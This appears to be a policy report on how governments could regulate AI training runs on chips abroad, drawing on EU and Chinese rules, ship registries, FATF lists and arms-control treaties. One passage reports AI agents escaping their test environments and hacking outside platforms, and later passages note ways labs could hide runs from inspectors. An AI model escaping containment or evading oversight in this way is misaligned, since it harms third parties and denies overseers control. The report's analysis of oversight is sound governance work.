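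Challengers will probably argue in court that California may not regulate what happens outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in Iowa. That precedent helps defend the duty to publish a report when releasing a model in California, but it is less useful for defending SB 53's duties on unreleased models, at least if the developer is based outside the state. If Congress overrode both state laws without replacing them, it would remove some of the few American safety duties that still apply when a lab computes in the Gulf.

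### China's rules on public services

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities.

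Training abroad doesn't exempt a provider from these rules. The provider must use lawfully obtained training data and, if inspectors ask, explain where the data came from and how the algorithm works. Regulators can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. But the tests mostly cover content. An official standard from 2024 requires testers to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. A model could pass by refusing to discuss banned political topics, even if nobody had checked whether it could help with a cyberattack.

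### One model from Johor

Suppose a Chinese firm rents 100,000 H100s in Johor and trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. The firm's duties under the European and Chinese rules depend on what it does with the model.

| Use of the model | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under China's service rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access in Europe only | Notify the Commission, appoint a representative, document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a data summary, test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | None |
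| Offers a chatbot in mainland China only | None | Pass a security assessment, register the algorithm, use lawful training data, label AI-generated content |
| Uses it only inside the company | Probably none, unless the model is essential to a product sold in Europe or affects people's rights there | None |

China's export controls could apply in all three cases if the firm sent code from Hangzhou to Johor. Otherwise, the firm in the last row could train the model without testing it or telling any government that it exists. If the firm sold the model in both markets, it would have both sets of duties, but only the European set includes testing for the dangers that an international commitment on AI would probably cover.

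### Unreleased models and downloaded weights

Europe's exemption for internal use is narrow. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in work essential to a product or service for others. A firm that used its Johor model to run an online shop for German customers would therefore be covered by the Act. A lab that used a model only to help build its next one would have a better case for exemption, though according to the Act's preamble the duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. California avoids some of this uncertainty by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

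Incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the European rules cover harm during training or testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports a Commission official's view that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but can act if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.

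The Commission's own position is unclear. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that developers' duties run from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. A developer can also start training before deciding whether to sell in Europe. Even on the Commission's broader reading, an unreleased model that escaped from Johor and damaged only a hospital in Jakarta would probably fall outside the AI Office's remit.

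Once a model's weights are freely downloadable, a regulator can't recall the copies. The EU exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Instead of complying, a developer might forbid Europeans to use the weights, as Meta did in the licences for some of its Llama models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product anyway can become responsible for it as the provider, and would then have to document a training run it had no part in. China's rules apply to services offered to the public, so a developer that only publishes weights may leave the assessment to whoever builds a chatbot on them.

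### What a regulator can check from a distance

The EU AI Office can test a model trained in Johor as well as one trained in Paris, because the weights behave the same way wherever they were trained. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers to demand documents and commission independent evaluations, with access to source code if necessary. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily let the other test its country's models, but these powers would let a third party test both.

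The office would find it much harder to check how the developer had trained the model. The July 2026 amendments let its officials enter business premises only in the EU. The power also concerns AI products built on a company's own model. Inspectors could visit an Alibaba office in Frankfurt but would need Malaysia's consent to enter a data centre in Johor. They would have to rely on the firm's documents to learn how many FLOP it had used, whether the model had ever escaped and whether anyone was guarding the servers.

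Firms do not always report such information. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. If officials in Brussels can fail to receive a report from a company they deal with regularly, they are unlikely to learn of an incident at a little-known start-up's cluster in Malaysia.

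A fine is also difficult to collect from a firm with no assets in Europe. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop handling Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

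### Whether firms would give up a market

Defenders of sales rules reply that the EU, a market of about 450 million people, is too valuable to leave. The record mostly supports them, although many of the disputes concerned privacy or competition law rather than AI safety. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023, then returned after making privacy changes. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU two months after releasing it in 180 other countries. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months late. Meta paused its assistant's European launch in 2024, then released a more limited version in March 2025.

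Companies have also changed products because of the AI Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will put a hidden watermark in the text of future Claude models to comply with it. The Commission has pressed for access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a spokesman said in May that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. The Commission can now demand to evaluate a model and can restrict its sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that refused would therefore risk losing its European customers.

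Meta's Llama models are the main counterexample. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld from Europe the versions that could process images, and it kept a similar restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. It could do this while still selling advertising there. The decision also shows a weakness in using market access for safety. Withholding a model protects Europeans only from its official release, and Meta had already trained these models and released them everywhere else.

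A government also cannot use market access to control firms that have given up its market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing's service rules do not reach their training in the Gulf. Beijing does have leverage over Alibaba and ByteDance, which could hardly survive without Chinese customers. It could require outside testing of any large model offered in China, including those trained in Johor, and could require companies to test their unreleased models to keep their licences to operate in China. Washington could do the same to American labs in Abu Dhabi, because they depend on American customers, but Congress has not made testing a condition of selling to those customers.

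## Ship registries, port inspection and financial blacklists as models for offshore compute

Shipowners and money launderers avoided their home governments' rules long before AI developers did. Owners registered ships in countries with few requirements, and launderers used banks that made few checks on customers. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in port and by publishing lists of countries with weak financial controls. Since 2023 researchers have proposed adapting both methods to AI.

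### Flags of convenience

No country has territory on the high seas, so international law puts each ship under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it, called the flag state. The owner chooses that country. In 1922 two American passenger liners switched to the Panamanian flag, which let them serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register to foreign owners in 1948, and other countries followed. Seafarers' unions call such registrations "flags of convenience", while the industry prefers the term "open registries".

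An owner who registers in Liberia pays fees based on the ship's size instead of tax on its profits, and can hire a cheaper crew from almost anywhere. Banks are comfortable with the big open registries because they know how the law there protects a ship mortgage. Some owners also want lax inspections or anonymity.

The ten largest open registries hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, and Liberia alone holds 18.1%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek companies own one of the world's largest fleets, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag. Large ships are especially likely to use open registries. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* puts Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands at 16.2% of the world's vessels but 46.5% of its carrying capacity.

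The main treaty on the subject, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) (United Nations, 1982), is meant to rule out purely nominal registration. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, without defining the term. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register, survey ships regularly, make sure that officers are qualified and investigate serious accidents, among other duties. According to a legal commentary on i-law, the article describes these duties in detail, but enforcing them is very difficult in practice. A government that thinks a flag state is neglecting its duties can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

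Attempts to strengthen the link between ships and their flag states failed. A 1986 United Nations convention would have required flag states to have their own nationals among a ship's owners or crew, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that other states cannot treat a registration as invalid because the link is weak. The companies that run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries have their head offices in Virginia, so an owner may never deal with anyone in either country.

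A treaty that required a "genuine link" between an AI firm and its home state, without defining the term, would probably work no better than the same requirement in the law of the sea has worked for ships. The headquarters test is already more precise than that requirement.

### Inspection in port

Governments got better results from inspecting the ships themselves. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and share their findings. It now has 28 members, including Canada, though Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

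The memorandum relies entirely on existing safety standards. Inspectors apply the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Labour Organization, even to ships whose flag states never joined them. An owner therefore cannot avoid the standards by choosing a flag state that rejected them.

A shared database rates each ship's risk from its age, type, flag and record, and riskier ships get more frequent inspections. If inspectors find a serious fault, the port can detain the ship until the owner repairs it, and the owner loses money each day it is held. If ports detain a ship from a poorly ranked flag three times within two or three years, the ship can lose access to the whole region. In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 60% of them, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times and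 banned 19.

The Paris MoU also ranks flags that have had at least 30 inspections in three years. It compares each flag's detentions with the number that would result if inspectors detained 7% of ships. For N inspections, the upper and lower limits are:

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The rest are grey. Panama had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, which gives limits of 369 and 433. It had 338 detentions, so it is on the white list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, nearly three times its upper limit of 15. Paris MoU's *2025 Performance lists* (2026) took effect in July 2026, with 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The standard is lenient. Inspectors now detain only about 4% of ships, so an average flag passes easily.

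Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas, the largest open registries, are all on the white list. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, found a possible weakness on at most one of 19 criteria for each. Foreign registration alone is therefore weak evidence that a ship is substandard.

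Panama's recent record suggests that rankings can change how a registry behaves. Panama was on the Paris MoU's grey list in 2025, when Lloyd's List described its new age limits for ships and its removal of "shadow fleet" vessels, which carry sanctioned cargo such as Iranian oil. The Maritime Executive attributes Panama's return to the white list partly to stricter screening and better inspections, and says the registry lost about 5% of its tonnage as a result. But Panama also focused on high-risk ships before they reached Paris MoU ports, which could raise its ranking without improving the fleet as a whole by as much. Ships that one registry expels can also try to register under another flag.

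Inspections seem to make ships somewhat safer. In about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found that the number of faults fell by about 63% by the next inspection, though some of that fall would have happened anyway because owners make routine repairs. Knapp and Franses estimated in 2007 that one inspection reduced a ship's chance of a very serious accident by about 5%. But standards have not risen steadily. The detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not identify a single cause.

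Port inspection also reaches only ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at a port.

### Grey and black lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to coordinate action against money laundering. It published 40 recommendations the following year and has revised them several times. FATF, which cannot fine a country or arrest anyone, relies mainly on mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine whether a country's laws meet the recommendations and how well the authorities enforce those laws. The most powerful members are also evaluated, and the evaluation of the United States included a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026).

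FATF puts a country on its grey list if the country has serious weaknesses but agrees to fix them by set deadlines. In June 2026 it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, and FATF can call on other countries to take measures against them. A grey listing does not forbid any transaction, so it costs a country money only if banks and investors respond by demanding more checks, charging more or leaving.

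Estimates of that cost vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Kida and Paetzold separated the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows, such as interest rates and growth, using lasso, a statistical method that picks the most relevant influences from a long list. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, measured quarterly. Their charts show inflows starting to recover soon after the fall.

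Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle, who found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer cross-border payments. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their figure should be lower than the IMF paper's, because they tried to exclude changes banks had already made during the evaluation. They also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

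The fear of being listed may matter as much as the actual cost. La Trobe University (2024) found that people had strategically used predictions of economic harm to get countries to comply. In some countries, businesses and civil society used these predictions to press their own governments. But a country can comply with FATF's standards without reducing money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show whether laundering fell.

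### The UAE on the grey list

FATF's 2020 evaluation of the United Arab Emirates was highly critical, according to Vixio's *FATF Takes UAE Off Greylist* (2024). FATF added the country to its grey list in March 2022 (*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2022) and removed it on 23 February 2024, after less than two years, compared with four years for Pakistan.

According to Investment International, the reforms that FATF recognised included an executive office to combat money laundering, a special court for financial crime and new guidelines for banks and other businesses. The government set up the executive office in 2021, before the listing, which suggests that the threat of being listed was already having an effect.

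The listing did little visible damage. Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose to about $31 billion in 2023, the country's last full year on the list. High oil prices and money leaving Russia may have hidden a loss. Bloomberg's *UAE Removed From Watchdog’s Dirty Money List in Fast Turnaround* (2024) cites an analyst's view that removal could lower bank fees and increase trade. But the government seems to have cared about the list mainly because Dubai and Abu Dhabi want to be respectable financial centres.

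The UAE continued enforcement after it left the list. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE confiscates Dh4.23 billion in 2025 anti-money laundering crackdown*, reports that the authorities confiscated 4.23 billion dirhams, or about $1.15 billion, in 2025. That doesn't show whether money laundering fell, and the UAE had another evaluation coming in 2026. Still, the UAE built courts and offices to get off a list that carried no formal penalties, so it might do something similar to keep its reputation as a host for AI.

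### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want to apply these methods to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving individual firms to national regulators. The scheme would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for developing and using advanced AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
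3. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to adopt the trade restrictions in order to be certified. Normally, a government that wants to punish a cheating country has to accept some harm to itself and persuade others to join in. Under this scheme, the restrictions would already be in every member's law, so governments would have to act together to avoid punishing the cheat. But if a big market left the scheme, others might follow.

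Civil aviation may be the closest model for overseeing offshore compute. A United Nations agency audits how each country supervises its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar all of a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the country fails to meet the agency's standards. An airline can therefore lose its American routes because its government's inspectors are poor, which gives it a reason to want better inspectors.

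Trager and colleagues outline a national licensing system. Developers would need a licence to train a model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need one, and would have to account for the chips they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train the most advanced models. The FLOP threshold is now very low. A tenant with 758 H100s, the limit in America's November rule, would pass it in 19 days. But the chip threshold would still cover Speedmatrix, which had ordered about 70,000 chips. Speedmatrix would have needed a licence from Malaysia and would have had to report Alibaba if it trained a large model there.

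The scheme mostly avoids the need to decide an AI firm's nationality. Malaysia would be responsible for training runs in Johor, whether the developer was Chinese, American or Singaporean. A lab could escape an agreement between Washington and Beijing about their own firms by moving from China to Singapore, but it would still need a licence from Singapore if Singapore wanted to stay certified.

One reason to certify countries is to protect commercial secrets. American and Chinese labs would not welcome international inspectors who might pass their methods to competitors. Under the proposal, only each country's own regulator would need to see inside its labs. That would reassure labs less when they compute abroad, since a Chinese lab in Johor would have to admit Malaysian officials. Countries without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor firms for them.

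*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats FATF, ICAO and the IMO as models for an AI body that checks how well countries regulate. It mentions a more intrusive option, in which international inspectors would visit large data centres much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical of intergovernmental bodies. It argues that the United States should concentrate on governing AI at home, and that private organisations are the best route to later international cooperation because they work across borders more easily than governments. Shipping offers some evidence on this. Many flag states delegate ship surveys to classification societies, which are private bodies paid by shipowners. The Paris MoU rates 11 of these organisations high, 18 medium and three low, but it also reports an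 increase in serious faults for which such organisations were responsible. Private inspectors can evidently do the work, but in shipping public inspectors check on them, and AI has no equivalent.

### Matching the parts

| Part of the older system | Closest match for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ship registry | The country where the developer has its headquarters | Moving a head office is harder than changing a flag |
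| Genuine link | Executives, staff and assets that the home government can reach | The link is real for most large labs |
| Port | A market where the developer sells its model, or a supplier of chips | A developer can skip a market more easily than it can do without chips |
| Detention | A ban on selling the model, or a power cut at the data centre | Copies of the model may run elsewhere |
| List of flags or countries | A list of certified host states | There are few training runs to judge hosts by |

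The obvious equivalent of a port is a market where AI firms sell their models, but a market is easier to avoid. Very few ships can avoid every port, because they earn money by carrying cargo into them. A lab, however, can escape rules on sales by keeping a model for its own research, much as a substandard tanker can pass the French coast without calling at Le Havre.

Buying chips is a better match for a ship's port call, because data centres regularly need new ones. A supplier could refuse an operator with a bad record, as ports refuse ships. This would put pressure on operators and hosts over several years, but it would do little to stop a single dangerous model, because a chip seller cannot know what a customer will train.

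A more serious problem is that models can be copied. Detaining an unsafe ship keeps it from sailing, but blocking a model in Germany does not stop anyone from running copies in Johor. Inspectors would therefore need to act before the weights leave the data centre, which is more like surveying a ship in the shipyard than inspecting it in port. Foreign inspectors could do that only with the host country's consent.

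In another way, AI is easier to regulate than shipping. A shipowner who dislikes Panama's new rules can change flags in days and keep the ship, but the owner of a data centre in Johor cannot move the building. An AI developer can still rent elsewhere, so pressure on a host country would fall mainly on landlords and cloud operators. They would have good reason to lobby their government for certification, as businesses in some countries did over FATF's lists.

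An AI list could put considerable pressure on Malaysia. Its economy produces about RM500 billion a quarter, so on Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate an average grey listing would cut its inflows by RM6.5 billion to RM13 billion. Malaysia approved an average of RM41 billion a quarter in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. An AI list would have an effect of about the same size if it deterred between a sixth and a third of that investment. Banks might well enforce such a list, since lenders reacted to the Megaspeed affair before Malaysia's government did.

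### Who would draw up the list

The Paris MoU has authority partly because many countries inspect ships under a common procedure, publish the results, and rank their own flags alongside everyone else's. FATF also evaluates its founding members. The supply of advanced AI chips depends far more on one country, the United States. Its threat to penalise countries that tolerate evasion already works somewhat like a list, but Washington alone decides who goes on it, for reasons related to China. If Washington also judged which hosts were safe, Beijing would assume that American allies would pass. An AI list could persuade both governments only if both had a say in the standards and accepted evaluations of themselves.

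Agreeing on those standards may take a long time. FATF published its recommendations in 1990 and its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, so countries had a decade to learn what it expected of them. AI has no comparable text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the governments it examined covered the same four functions in similar terms but differed in nearly everything else. Seventeen of them define which models their rules cover, and 15 of those 17 use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. Two governments can align a number such as 10^25 FLOP much more easily than descriptions that their officials interpret separately.

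An AI list would also rely on little data. Even the Paris MoU's formula is unstable for flags with few inspections. Canada made the white list with 35 inspections and no detentions, while India, with 45 inspections, fell to the grey list because of a single detention. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a host such as Malaysia might have fewer than 30 of them in three years. Evaluators would have to judge the host's laws, staff and inspections, as FATF does, instead of counting failures. A host can improve on paper without catching any violators, and governments can keep disputing such judgements.

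Despite these difficulties, a few countries could begin and admit others later, as Trager and colleagues suggest. The Paris MoU doubled its membership that way, but its founders controlled ports that shipowners could hardly avoid. A group of AI hosts without the United States could not put similar pressure on developers, because it could not threaten to withhold chips.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

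A data centre on a ship would combine both problems, because it could train models and also sail away. Under UNCLOS, a coastal state has jurisdiction over installations for economic purposes up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, so a platform moored off Johor would probably come under Malaysia or one of its neighbours. On the high seas, a ship would come under its flag state's jurisdiction. If a Chinese lab rented chips on a Liberian-flagged ship there, Liberia would be the host state and would need to be certified.

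But a large training run at sea would be hard to hide or supply. If each chip used as much power as in Speedmatrix's lease, 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, nearly twice the output of the largest container ships' main engines. Five months of training would burn around 100,000 tonnes of fuel oil. Unless the ship carried a nuclear reactor, it would have to meet tankers or visit ports, where officials could refuse to serve it.

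The law is stricter for satellites than for ships. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so a home government would have a clearer legal duty to supervise its lab's chips in orbit than in Abu Dhabi.

There is little computing in orbit to supervise so far. The American start-up Starcloud put one H100 into orbit in November 2025, which would need about 40,000 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. But in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. If such a network were built, a government could order the company to shut it down or cut its links to the ground, but inspectors could not visit it and would have to examine the hardware before launch.

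## How an international agreement could cover compute abroad

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without outside testing, they would also have to agree which training runs each is responsible for. A government could be responsible for runs on chips in its territory, by firms headquartered there, by its citizens anywhere, or on chips it supplies. Any one of these rules alone would miss important runs.

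### Four clauses compared

The table assumes that the United States and China are the only parties.

| Each party answers for | Runs it would cover abroad | What it would miss if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| All compute on its soil | None | Alibaba in Johor, OpenAI in Abu Dhabi |
| All firms headquartered there | Both of those | A Chinese start-up that has moved its head office to Singapore |
| All its nationals anywhere | That start-up, if its founders are still Chinese citizens | Founders who have changed citizenship, foreign staff, and companies if the clause names only people |
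| All chips it supplies | Any run on new American chips | Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and chips sold before the treaty |

A clause that makes each country responsible for training on its own soil is the easiest to enforce. It would make the United States responsible for ByteDance if the company trained a model in Virginia, which a clause based on headquarters would not. But it would also give labs a reason to move their training to a country outside the treaty.

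A clause that bound each country's nationals wherever they work would keep a firm from escaping the agreement by leaving China, but it would also apply to the many Chinese citizens who work at American labs. Beijing could then prosecute an engineer over a training run in San Francisco that American officials had approved. The parties could avoid this by accepting each other's tests.

A workable treaty would probably rank its clauses on jurisdiction. The member country where the chips are located would inspect them, and the member country where a firm has its headquarters would be responsible for the firm's runs in countries that had not joined. The clause on nationals would then matter mainly for firms that had moved both their chips and their headquarters out of member countries. Members would also have to count all the FLOP used to train a model, across every site and including the training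 of any weights it started from, so that a lab could not evade the limit by splitting a run.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bases jurisdiction on both territory and nationality. Article VII requires each party to make the convention's prohibitions part of its criminal law at home. The party must then extend that law to prohibited acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". Natural persons are human beings, so the duty to punish conduct abroad does not cover companies. If an AI treaty copied these words, a party's duty would extend to its nationals working as engineers for a lab in Johor, but not to the lab itself.

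Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals with toxic chemicals for peaceful uses, covers a party's territory "or anywhere under their jurisdiction or control", according to the summary in *National Implementation Measures* by the verification group VERTIC. If an AI treaty used the same wording, governments could disagree about whether a cluster that Alibaba rents in Malaysia is under China's control, so the treaty would need to mention subsidiaries and rented chips explicitly.

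A clause covering acts abroad takes little drafting to put into national law. Hong Kong's chemical weapons bill prohibited the weapons in one clause and in the next extended the ban to acts elsewhere by Chinese nationals who are Hong Kong permanent residents, according to a Legislative Council paper. Mainland China's criminal law already applies to citizens abroad, so Beijing would mainly have to make untested training a crime.

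Many governments still lack complete laws to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's organisation, the OPCW (2025), counted 166 of 193 parties that had reported an implementing law by July 2025. The other 27 had either passed no law or not reported one. Only 130 of the reported laws covered all the basic measures, two more than a year earlier, according to a statement on the OPCW's website. At that pace, the remaining 63 countries would need over 30 years to pass such laws.

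Prosecutions for conduct abroad are rarer still. The best-known case is that of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq ingredients for mustard gas in the 1980s. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, because his sales came before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's main achievement, the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023, came from inspecting sites that governments had declared. Those inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined.

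### The Anti-Bribery Convention

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 is a closer precedent for an AI treaty because it covers companies that do abroad what they could not do at home. More than 40 countries have joined, including the United States but not China, Malaysia or the UAE. Each member must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials "directly or through intermediaries", and must hold companies liable as well as people. An AI treaty could use the phrase about intermediaries to cover cloud resellers.

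Under Article 4, a party must prosecute bribery that takes place even partly on its territory. If it normally prosecutes its citizens for crimes committed abroad, it must do so for bribery too. When several parties could prosecute the same case, they consult about which of them should. Malaysia and Singapore normally refuse legal assistance if the conduct is not a crime under their own law. Article 9 would help with this obstacle, because bribery automatically meets that requirement between parties to the convention.

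Enforcement of foreign-bribery laws has depended on a few countries. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, classed only two of 47 exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers in 2022, down from seven in 2018. The United States has brought large cases against foreign companies, such as the German manufacturer Siemens in 2008. But in February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the American foreign-bribery law, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage.

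Article 5 forbids governments to let "considerations of national economic interest" or relations with another state influence a prosecution. But in 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the British company BAE's arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence. The British government cited national security, which the article does not mention, and Britain's highest court accepted the decision. A prosecutor who wanted to charge an American lab over a run in Abu Dhabi could face similar pressure.

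The OECD convention at least makes such failures public, because experts from other parties review each country's laws and cases and publish their criticism. They can do this because bribery cases end up in court. Training an untested AI model leaves no victim to complain, so a treaty on training would first need a way to find the training runs.

### Current proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities. These rules would apply wherever the chips are, so Malaysia would have to declare the clusters in Johor if it joined. The draft would also restrict chip supplies to countries that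 stay out. A ban at 10^24 FLOP is far stricter than a testing rule, and neither the United States nor China has shown any interest in it.

Governments have signed one general treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mostly exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would not usually cover a training run, whether at home or abroad.

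U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and would later require a government charter for any company that builds or sells them. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to every "person or entity", with up to 20 years in prison for people and dissolution for companies. They also want export controls and international agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries. The summary includes nothing about foreign subsidiaries or American labs that compute abroad.

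That silence could matter in court because American judges presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia, and Congress had to amend the law to cover such workers. A court might likewise find that "person or entity" does not cover a run in Abu Dhabi, though the charter requirement would apply once the lab sold the model in America.

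An earlier Sanders bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new American data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. By itself, this would push construction abroad, so the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers. Export restrictions written for safety are rare, and few host states would qualify for unrestricted exports under this one today.

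Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a different law in November. As Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the law would apply to companies at or near the frontier, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. According to Parekh, Amodei intends the same principles to guide state and foreign laws. None of the provisions Parekh describes depends on where a company's chips are. Such a law would work well for offshore computing if it defined a company to include its subsidiaries.

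In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside the labs with access like an employee's, and he calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. This would also help with runs abroad, because an evaluator in San Francisco could read the job logs of a cluster in Abu Dhabi without asking the Emirati government for anything. A lab could still hide a run by keeping it off the systems the evaluator sees.

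The talks between Washington and Beijing have not reached this level of detail. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China in September for AI incidents. If a model escaped from a Chinese lab's cluster in Johor, it is unclear which government would be expected to call. When Trump met Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Neither side has published a text on who is responsible for firms that compute abroad.

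### Checking a site in another country

A treaty body would have four main ways to check a foreign site. A register would record where chips are supposed to be, location checks could confirm that they are still there, cloud companies could report who is renting them, and inspectors could visit to see whether the reports are true.

A register would be easiest to start at the factory, since a single foundry in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips. It would miss chips already in use, but their share of the world's AI computing power would perhaps shrink quickly. If the total computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, chips sold before the register began would make up 40% of the total after one year (1 ÷ 2.5) and 16% after two. The register would then cover the other 84% without anyone having to search for old chips. But the old chips would still be more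 than enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

Reports by cloud companies would show how large any training run could have been, but a company like Megaspeed depends on the customer it reports on. Inspectors could check its reports against the electricity meter and the network equipment.

Inspections need the host's consent and have to come as a surprise. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. Twelve hours would be enough to delete a cluster's logs but not to remove 100,000 chips. No party has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

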